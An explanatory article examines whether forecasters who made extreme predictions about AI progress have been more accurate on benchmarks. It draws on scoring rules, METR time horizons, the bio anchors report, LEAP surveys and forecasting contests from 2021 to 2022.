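# Extreme and measured forecasters of AI progress: their accuracy on benchmarks and what it says about trust

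## The argument from track record and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting AI progress means putting dates, quantities or probabilities on what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and on what will follow from it. Forecasters use surveys of researchers, prediction markets, tournaments with prizes for accuracy, and models that project computing power forward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which range from the next few years to the middle of the century. AGI is roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do.

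Nobody can grade a forecast about 2040 yet. But many people who make such forecasts also make nearer ones, such as what score an AI system will reach on a particular test by the end of a given year, and a good number of those can now be checked. Some of them sounded outlandish at the time. An *extreme forecaster* here is someone whose forecasts lie far from the consensus of informed people at the time. A *measured forecaster* stays near that consensus, or near past rates of change. According to the argument from track record, if extreme forecasters did better on the questions that can now be checked, we should trust them more on the rest.

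### Five premises

That inference takes several steps, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

1. An observer can identify the extreme forecasters.
2. On AI benchmarks, they were more accurate than the measured ones.
3. This accuracy shows skill.
4. The skill transfers to long-range claims that nobody can check yet.
5. So trust should move towards the extreme forecasters.

Identifying them requires dated forecasts and a record of what informed people expected at the time. A list made from memory is unreliable because people forget the bold forecasters who were wrong.

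To compare the accuracy of extreme and measured forecasters, an analyst needs both groups' answers to the same questions, given at about the same time, and must count misses as well as hits. Calling a forecaster skilled is a stronger claim than calling them accurate. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines skill as a tendency to perform consistently well relative to others, over enough questions that luck matters less. Being the most accurate forecaster on a single question is therefore little evidence of skill.

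The hardest step to support is the one from short-run accuracy to long-run accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasoning for it. Policymakers cannot wait decades to learn who was right, so they could find the people with the best short-run accuracy and rely on their long-run forecasts. This works only if people who are more accurate in the short run are also more accurate in the long run, and testing that requires collecting both kinds of forecast from the same people and waiting for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament built for this purpose, with questions that come due around 2024, 2030 and 2050. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points to two obstacles, slow feedback and the difficulty of finding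 nearer events that stand in for distant ones. Sarma and colleagues add that good calibration on short-range questions (events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) does not guarantee accuracy about events without precedent.

The size of the shift in trust depends on how much trust each side had to begin with and on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to the outcome divided by the probability another gave to it.

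### Who the forecasters are

Studies of AI forecasting mostly compare four groups, and recruit them in very different ways.

*Superforecasters* are generalists chosen for the accuracy of their past forecasts, without regard to their knowledge of machine learning. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, funded five university groups to compete at predicting world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, asked volunteers from around the world the kinds of questions intelligence analysts face, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the superforecasters as the most accurate 2% in each tournament year. Good Judgment Inc. maintains the list of superforecasters and adds high scorers from its public forecasting site.

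Researchers choose *domain experts* for what they know about a field, whatever their forecasting record. For their panel, which began in June 2025, Murphy and colleagues invited highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, and 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. The people who accept such invitations differ from those who decline. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement with close links to work on AI risk, made up 14% of the invitees and 28% of the respondents. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the invitees and 8% of the respondents. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for both differences.

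The *AI safety community*, the people who study or closely follow the dangers of advanced AI, has no membership list to sample from. The best-known source for its forecasts is AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, an online form open to anyone. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that most of them came from AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and describes them as junior, with fairly short timelines (they expected AI to match people at nearly all tasks soon) and a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Two things make the forecasts harder to score. Respondents could skip questions, so two people's averages may rest on different questions. OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the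 survey was open, which gave late respondents information that early ones lacked.

The people in the *public* group were not entirely typical of the public. Murphy and colleagues approached about 2,600 people who had shown unusual engagement in earlier studies, recruited more older Republicans and people without a college degree, and weighted the roughly 1,400 participants to match the US population.

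The groups overlap. Murphy and colleagues counted anyone who works on AI safety as affiliated with Effective Altruism, so their expert panel includes part of the AI safety community. They also paid the groups differently, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. A gap in accuracy between superforecasters and experts could therefore come from talent, knowledge or the extra time. Each of the four groups also contains people close to the consensus and people far from it, so none of them is equivalent to the extreme forecasters.

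### Benchmarks and resolution

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for measuring what an AI system can do. FrontierMath, for example, consists of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days, written so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. A forecaster can predict a precise result, such as the highest percentage any AI model will have scored on it by the end of 2027.

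The question *resolves* when someone determines its answer from what happened, using rules fixed in advance. Without such rules, forecasters who disagree can each claim afterwards to have been right. Careful drafting does not always prevent this. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school classrooms because their forecasters had read it in opposing ways. If reliable data are not available on the resolution date, they plan to use the panel's best estimate of the true value. The panellists themselves will vote to resolve one question, on whether progress up to 2030 will have been slow, moderate or rapid, so its outcome will be more subjective than a test score.

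Benchmarks are useful for comparing forecasters because they produce scores quickly. But Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum. After that, the scores no longer distinguish a forecaster who expected a strong system from one who expected a much stronger system.

### The time horizon

One measure has no fixed ceiling in principle, and for that reason it turns up in many recent forecasts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation, which evaluates AI systems, arrives at it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task (for some tasks it relies on estimates). It then runs an AI system six times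 on every task and fits a curve to the chance of success as tasks get longer. With t for the length of a task and h₅₀ for the 50% horizon, the curve has this form:

odds of success = (h₅₀ / t)ᵏ

The *50% time horizon*, h₅₀, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, so the odds are even. The *80% time horizon* is the shorter length at which it predicts success 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. The number k measures how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the odds halve each time the task length doubles, so a system with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. If k is 0.5, its 80% horizon is fifteen minutes.

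The figure measures human working time, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a horizon of about two hours doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR (2026) puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

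Margins of error matter most when grading forecasts. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Suppose one person had forecast three hours and another seven. Scoring them against the published estimate would rank one above the other, but the interval is too wide to tell which was closer to the truth. The 80% horizon adds little independent evidence because it is derived from the same two-parameter curve, and METR points out that a system's 80% figure can fall when the system improves on the hardest tasks. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that its task suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

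### Scoring rules

For a yes-or-no event, write p for the probability a forecaster gave, and o for the outcome: 1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not. The two common scores are

Brier score = (p − o)²

log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

A lower Brier score is better, and a perfect one is 0. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) A higher log score is better, and the best possible value is also 0. The two scores differ most for extreme forecasts. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a log score of minus infinity.

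Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone thinks an event has probability q and reports p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. But as Murphy and colleagues note, large rewards for top performers alone give people a reason to report more extreme forecasts than they believe, since a middling score earns nothing.

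Now take two forecasters and an event that both consider unlikely. The cautious one gives it 2%, the bolder one 9%.

| | Cautious (2%) | Bolder (9%) | Difference for the bolder forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens, Brier score | 0.9604 | 0.8281 | better by 0.1323 |
| Event happens, log score | −3.912 | −2.408 | better by 1.504 |
| No event, Brier score | 0.0004 | 0.0081 | worse by 0.0077 |
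| No event, log score | −0.020 | −0.094 | worse by 0.074 |

When the event happens, the bolder forecaster gains about 17 times as much on the Brier score, and about 20 times as much on the log score, as they would have lost if it hadn't. Both forecasters score badly because they thought the event unlikely, but the gap between their scores is wide.

This is not a flaw in the scoring rules, because events given low probabilities should happen rarely, and the small losses add up when they don't happen. Over twenty such questions on which nothing happens, the bolder forecaster falls behind by 1.48 on the log score, almost as much as they would gain from a single hit. If one of the twenty events happens, they come out ahead by 0.10, and if two happen, by 1.67. The two forecasters break even when the true frequency of such events is about 4.7% on the log score and exactly 5.5% on the Brier score.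 A single event that the bolder forecaster thought more likely therefore means little until we know how many similar events they also thought fairly likely that never happened.

The answer to many AI forecasting questions is a number rather than a yes or no. The simplest score is the distance between the forecast x and the outcome y, either |x − y| or its square. Plain distance is misleading for quantities that grow by doubling. If a time horizon turns out to be 8 hours, forecasts of 2 hours and 14 hours both miss by 6 hours, but the first is two doublings too low and the second is about 0.8 of a doubling too high. The number of doublings between forecast and outcome, |log₂(x / y)|, is the fairer measure.

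A single number also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. Murphy and colleagues therefore ask for 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and score each with a lopsided penalty. The forecaster expects the outcome to exceed the 75th percentile only a quarter of the time. If it does, the penalty per point is three times as large as when the outcome falls below that value. Giving too narrow a range therefore increases the penalty when the outcome lands well outside it.

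### Baselines

A score by itself cannot tell anyone whether a forecaster is good. Some questions are easy, and a raw average mostly reflects which questions a person happened to answer. The usual remedy is to compare the forecast with what a mechanical rule would have produced:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / baseline's error)

A score of zero means the forecaster did as well as the rule, and a negative score means they did worse. The weakest rule spreads probability evenly over every possible answer. In an analysis of AI forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, Open Philanthropy treats a log score above zero as better than chance in this sense. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* uses two more demanding rules for the institute's 2022 tournament. One predicts no change, and the other, *trend extrapolation*, continues the past rate of change.

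For AI benchmarks, trend extrapolation is the baseline to beat, because scores have been rising for years and continuing the trend already predicts a lot of progress. Suppose a time horizon of 2 hours has been doubling every seven months, close to the long-run rate METR reports. The trend then points to 8 hours after fourteen months. A measured forecaster predicts 3 hours, an extreme one predicts 12, and the outcome is 9. The extreme forecaster missed by 0.42 of a doubling and the measured one by 1.58, but extrapolating the trend would have missed by only 0.17. Against that baseline, the extreme forecaster's skill is −1.4 and the measured forecaster's is −8.3. The extreme forecaster did better mostly because the measured one predicted much less growth than the trend implied.

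The baseline also involves judgement, because someone has to choose the shape of the curve and the stretch of past data to fit. An exponential has fit METR's measurements better than a straight line, but a percentage score cannot keep doubling past 100. An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the outcome can make almost any forecaster look good or bad. Some events, such as the first AI solution to a famous open problem, have no past data series to extrapolate. The nearest substitute is a base rate, the share of comparable events that happened in a similar span of time, but people who disagree about AI tend to disagree about which events are comparable.

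## What counts as an extreme forecaster

The first premise of the argument from track record is that an observer can identify the extreme forecasters. In ordinary speech, "extreme" can mean a confident or alarming tone, a position far from the consensus, a probability close to 0 or 1, or belief in an outlandish outcome. A person can be extreme in one of these senses but not the others. The argument relies on the second sense, distance from the consensus.

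### Four senses and how to measure them

*Tone* is how a forecast is worded. A researcher can measure it by removing the numbers and names from a set of forecasts and asking several readers to rate how certain and how alarmed each text sounds.

Measuring *distance from the consensus* takes a survey of informed people from about the same date. A simple measure is

distance = (forecast − median) / interquartile range

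where the interquartile range is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues described in 2025, supplies this kind of data. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's experts forecast what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs that AI discovered. Their median was 25%, with quartiles of 10% and 50%. A forecast of 90% lies 1.6 interquartile ranges above that median, but a forecast of 1% lies only 0.6 below it, because there is so little room underneath. On this scale almost every sceptic looks measured. Converting the percentages to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), fixes the problem. The enthusiast is then 1.5 ranges above the median and the sceptic 1.6 below.

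*Extremity of probability* is the absolute value of the log odds, so it can be measured without a survey. It is 0 for a forecast of 50%, about 2.2 for 10% or 90%, and about 3.9 for 2% or 98%. It depends heavily on the question, since any event described in enough detail should get a low probability.

*Outlandishness* is a property of the outcome, regardless of the probability anyone gives it. One measure is the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at Level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture is at Level 9 ("technology of the millennium"), and the rise of humans is at Level 10. The probability a person gives to AI reaching Level 9 or 10 by a given date then measures their belief in outlandish outcomes.

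### Cases that separate them

| Forecast | Tone | Distance from consensus | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calm 2% for an event that others also think unlikely | Measured | Small | Extreme | Depends on the event |
| "AI will certainly stall" | Confident | Large | Extreme | Ordinary |
| Near-certainty that AI will surpass all humans combined by 2030 | Confident | Large | Extreme | Outlandish |
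| The average LEAP expert's 11% for Level 10 by 2040 | Measured | None | Moderate | Outlandish |

A forecaster who gives an event a 2% chance is putting the odds at 49 to 1 against it, which is a strong claim however mildly they word it. Another forecaster who gives the same event 9% sounds bolder but has the less extreme probability. How far either forecast is from the consensus depends on everyone else's answers.

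The third row is a real forecast by Elon Musk, who leads xAI and Tesla. *Introducing LEAP* records that in December 2024 he put the probability at "~100%". The fourth row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). By spring 2026 the average expert on the panel gave an 11% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would compare with the rise of humans, and the average superforecaster gave 8.5%, so taking an outlandish outcome seriously no longer sets a forecaster apart from informed opinion.

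People listing extreme forecasters can easily overlook confident sceptics. In LEAP's first survey, experts gave a 15% chance that AI by 2040 would matter no more than a "technology of the year" such as the video recorder, and a 32% chance that it would matter at least as much as a technology of the millennium. Suppose a sceptic gives the first outcome a 95% chance and an enthusiast gives the second 95%. The sceptic is further from the consensus, because the sceptic's odds are about 108 times the experts' odds, while the enthusiast's are about 40 times.

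A fair test of extreme forecasters therefore has to include those who expected AI to stall. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that people kept predicting that AI was about to hit a wall, and it never did. This is an impression, not a scored list of dated forecasts, but it counts against any general claim that extreme forecasters do better. Wiblin also describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade of work before they were useful. Two months later, Karpathy compared the effect of new coding agents to a magnitude-9 earthquake. He used strong language both times, but his October opinion matched the general mood that month, so tone alone would have been a poor guide to whose views were unusual.

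The consensus can also be misread. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that LEAP's experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It changed its wording after a reader pointed out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone sure that 23% would choose it and someone guessing would both answer 23%, so the figure was not a probability of rapid progress.

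### The fate of biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a report, known as "biological anchors" or "bio anchors", on when AI might reach human level. Its central estimate was around 2050, which many experts at the time would have called early. Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reviews what Cotra got right and wrong.

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system and how fast the available computation was growing, then worked out when supply would reach the requirement. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the day, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. For the requirement, Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, the "anchors". Some started from the computing capacity of a human brain, and one counted all the computation in animal brains over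 the whole of evolution. Supply depended on spending, the price of computing and *algorithmic progress*, which means finding methods that get the same result from less computation. Stripped down, the calculation is

years to wait = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(growth factor per year)

Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, which would close the gap in a little under 22 years. According to data from Epoch AI, it actually grew 10.7-fold a year, which would close the gap in under 12 years. Cotra's full model was more complex and gave a later median than this calculation, but it was just as sensitive to the growth rate.

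Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra assumed was about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Cotra's main source was a study of how much less computation newer systems needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Its six data points imply that efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered that estimate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for a system that nobody had built. Later research found that progress is much slower on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet than on hard ones at the frontier. Cotra had said that this part of the model was the least researched.

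By 2022 Cotra's own estimate had moved to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. John Crox then reran Davidson's version with Epoch AI's growth figures and got 2030.

The best-known critics mostly attacked other parts of the report. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about advanced AI for decades, rejected the whole method, expected a new paradigm to overturn the calculation, and thought the date too late. Alexander judges that no such paradigm has appeared but that the objection to the date has held up. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that everything rested on Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, and mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety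 organisation Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, came closest. Hobbhahn expected faster algorithmic progress and thought the model overconfident because it used single values for uncertain quantities.

Cotra's report was measured in tone and spread its probabilities over many decades, but the outcome it described was outlandish. It is harder to say how far the report was from the consensus, because a date that once looked early now looks late to many people who follow AI closely.

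No one can yet score Cotra's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. It put roughly 25% on arrival by 2040. If human-level AI does arrive by then, someone who had given that 50% will have done better by a likelihood ratio of only 2. An arrival around 2030 would count more heavily against Cotra, whose model gave less than 10% to dates that early. Someone who had given those dates 50% would have done better by a ratio of more than 5.

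### A consensus that moves

Alexander describes current opinion on when AGI will arrive as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. LEAP's experts expect it later. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the survey of April and May 2026, their median year for AGI was 2050, almost exactly Cotra's date, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both medians are conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without that condition, the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving is some years later.

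Part of the difference comes from definitions. LEAP required a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even so, someone who forecasts 2035 is close to the consensus in one informed group and well outside it in another. Anyone who calls a forecaster extreme should name the comparison group as well as the date.

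LEAP asked its panellists about AI's impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again nine months later. For those who answered both times, the average expected level on the Technological Richter Scale changed as follows:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Forecasters' choices of the most likely level also shifted. The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

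In summer 2025, a forecast of Level 8 was half a level above the superforecasters' average. By spring, nine months later, the average had risen and the same forecast was only 0.11 above it. A forecast of Level 10 was still extreme, at about two levels above the average. Some participants' forecasts moved much more than the average did, with 15% raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

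Informed people moved towards the higher forecasts, but those forecasts may still turn out to be wrong in 2040. The shift does show why the date of the comparison matters, since a forecaster who was early and right looks ordinary when compared with today's opinion.

### Confidence and credibility

Readers without a survey of expert opinion often have little besides tone to judge a forecaster by. Psychologists have tested how reliable a guide tone is, mostly with witnesses and advisers rather than forecasters.

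Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that errors damage the credibility of confident witnesses more than that of hesitant ones. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, participants considered two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the hesitant one more credible. In two further experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn how well a witness's confidence matches the witness's accuracy.

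That correction depends on seeing the errors. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs. After each guess, a fictional adviser gave an estimate with a stated confidence that averaged either 95% or 30%, and participants could revise their guess. Half the advisers were right on the first five photographs and half were wrong. When participants could see the true weights, they rated confident advisers the most credible if they were right (4.00) and the least credible if they were wrong (2.23). Cautious advisers scored 3.67 when right and 2.84 when wrong.

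A second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate their adviser was. Participants who couldn't find out moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards a cautious one's, and the adviser's actual accuracy made no difference. Another group could check the adviser's accuracy at a small cost. People with a confident adviser were less likely to check, with 35% paying to do so at least once, compared with 53% of those with a cautious adviser.

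Forecasting AI is very different from guessing weights, but people who hear a claim about 2040 are in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback. People who hear a benchmark forecast for next December can soon check it. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) gives another reason to expect tone to matter here. It argues that confidence should sway people most on questions of judgement, where good arguments are hard to put into words. Even people who can see an adviser's record may not correct enough for overconfidence. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), participants discounted overconfident advisers, but by much less than they should have.

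How an adviser shows confidence also matters. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had 444 people choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task with a cash prize. Some participants read the candidates' statements about how well they had done in a practice round. Others watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds, and their confidence showed in posture and voice. In both conditions, more than two thirds first chose the confident candidate. After learning that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of those who had read the statements chose the cautious candidate, while 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one.

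The researchers' explanation is plausible deniability, since a written claim to have done better than most people can turn out false in a way that a relaxed posture can't. Among AI forecasters, we can measure the accuracy only of those who publish dates and probabilities. If the same explanation holds for them, they also risk more of their reputation than those who only sound certain.

### Whether moderates are better informed

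A measured position might reflect better information or a wish to sound reasonable. People who work on AI risk debated this in August 2025, after Buck Shlegeris (2025) argued for the first explanation in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used "moderates" for people who try to persuade AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures, and "radicals" for those who campaign for costly restrictions on AI development. These labels describe strategies, so a moderate may still hold alarming beliefs.

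Shlegeris's main argument was that moderates and radicals address different audiences. Moderates spend their time trying to persuade company staff who know the subject well, will notice a weak argument and often have something to teach them. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they have to win. Shlegeris thought this rewards radicals for confidence and simple messages, and gives them fewer occasions to change their minds. He cautioned that working inside an AI company can also distort people's judgement, and that a better-informed audience does not make the moderates' overall strategy right.

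Yudkowsky replied that moderates are people "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things". On this view, the circle around Open Philanthropy rewarded conclusions that let everyone keep sounding sensible, and this produced bio anchors and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%. Yudkowsky argued that people who followed the evidence instead ended up outside the consensus and got called extremists, but added that people who enjoy being extreme go wrong in their own way.

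Other participants objected that Yudkowsky had misdescribed one of Carlsmith's estimates, a correction Yudkowsky accepted, and that bio anchors had such a wide spread that it was never a confident forecast of 2050. Yudkowsky's own prediction was also loose. In 2021 Yudkowsky had declined to name a year, and said only that their own behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. Some argued that a correct forecast made in advance deserves credit, but that saying afterwards that the answer was obvious adds nothing to it. A defender of Yudkowsky compared bio anchors to a mathematical proof with an error in it. Even if it takes a counterexample to make people recheck the proof, the defender argued, the error was there all along, and it is worth asking why nobody saw it.

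A different criticism was that having an expert audience does not by itself make someone a good judge of AI, since physicists have one too. Moderates may get better feedback because they work on easier questions, and if so, their advantage may not extend to hard ones. Moderates who spend their days with company staff may also become reluctant to think badly of them.

Neither side measured anyone's accuracy, but economic theory supports the general worry about reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, modelled an expert who wants to appear well informed, and found that the expert typically does not report truthfully, even when the audience will later see what happened. The incentive to distort depends on the structure of the information, and people who have built a reputation on bold claims also have an audience to please, so the result gives no reason to think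 that only moderates are affected.

The investor and essayist Paul Graham (2019) distinguished two kinds of political moderate, and the same distinction would work for forecasters. Deliberate moderates take a middle position on every question, while accidental moderates make up their own minds on each one, so their opinions vary widely but average out near the middle. With a survey like LEAP, an analyst could calculate a person's distance from the median on each question and see how much it varies. A forecaster who is always close to the median may be accurate, since medians often are, but adds little to what the survey already provides.

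## What contests from 2021 to 2025 found about cautious forecasts

Extreme forecasters can beat the consensus on AI benchmarks only if the consensus is wrong, and several forecasting contests have measured how wrong it was. Most forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin. On other subjects in the same contests, forecasters expected too much.

### Steinhardt's contests

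In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked forecasters how well the best AI system would do on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH, which the group had built, contains problems from mathematics competitions. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the system. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, and competed for $5,000 in prizes on each question.

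When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected, while resistance to altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

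Steinhardt thought the MATH forecasts were too bold because they predicted a best score above 50% by 2025. When the group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because the problems were far beyond any AI system.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but explains less of the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the bold scenario AI 2027, published a forecast for the contest in 2021 that expected far too little progress. Lifland afterwards called it "quite poor" and thought the MATH result would very likely have landed above its 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast 2026 MATH scores without that limit. The score reached in 2022 was already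 around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Timing also explains much of the size of the miss. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, appeared on the day the question closed. Until then the best score was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that forecasters could have based their predictions on how fast scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. This is one example chosen in hindsight, but it suggests that a low starting score was a poor reason to expect slow progress.

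A year later the consensus had largely caught up with the pace of progress. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reported how Steinhardt's July 2022 forecasts for June 2023 had fared. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters had expected slightly more progress than Steinhardt and did slightly better overall. Hypermind's forecasters gave a good range for MATH but were again far too low on MMLU.

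Because there were only two questions, Steinhardt also checked whether the reasons behind the forecasts were right. Steinhardt had expected gains on MMLU to come mainly from larger models, and they did. For MATH, Steinhardt had listed several possible improvements and assumed that only some would happen, but most did. Steinhardt had also forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. Checking the reasons gives useful evidence about skill, because a forecaster can reach the right number by luck but is less likely to get most of the causes right too.

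The Metaculus crowd was about as close to the consensus as a forecaster can be. On these two questions, forecasters who had accounted for the previous year's surprise didn't need to be extreme to be right.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Open Philanthropy then tested whether the crowd tended to expect too much or too little progress. For each question, it calculated the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which the outcome fell. These percentiles would spread evenly between 0 and 100 if the crowd had no bias, and bunch towards the top if it expected too little progress.

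Across all 69 questions there was no sign of bias. But the questions came in four categories, and the errors differed between them:

- On benchmark scores, the crowd expected too little progress.
- On computing power and on the number of research papers, it expected too much.
- On economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, it also expected slightly too much, though by an amount that chance could explain.

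One interpretation is that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and economic effects lag behind. Open Philanthropy's analysis gives several reasons to doubt this. Some computing questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers posted over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most questions also came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

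When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often far too optimistic, with outcomes falling below the 10th percentile of its forecasts more often than between the 10th and the 50th. Someone who had raised all of the crowd's forecasts would have scored better on benchmarks but worse on papers and computing power. To do better overall, a forecaster had to know which kinds of progress would be fast.

The crowd was also not very accurate overall. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of its forecasts did worse than chance. A mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier, smaller set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020. This group averaged 1.77 on the 11 numerical questions with known answers and showed no bias. The two sets had different questions, so the higher score doesn't show that the earlier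 group was better at forecasting.

### The design of the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, directly compared superforecasters with domain experts. It had 169 participants. A post by Williams and the institute lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the introduction to the institute's series of posts, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison because the groups are so close in size.

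In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organisers, explained how they recruited experts. They wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, climate change, biological threats or nuclear weapons, and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants checked who had real expertise. Karger called the result a convenience sample, made up of experts willing to spend four months on the project.

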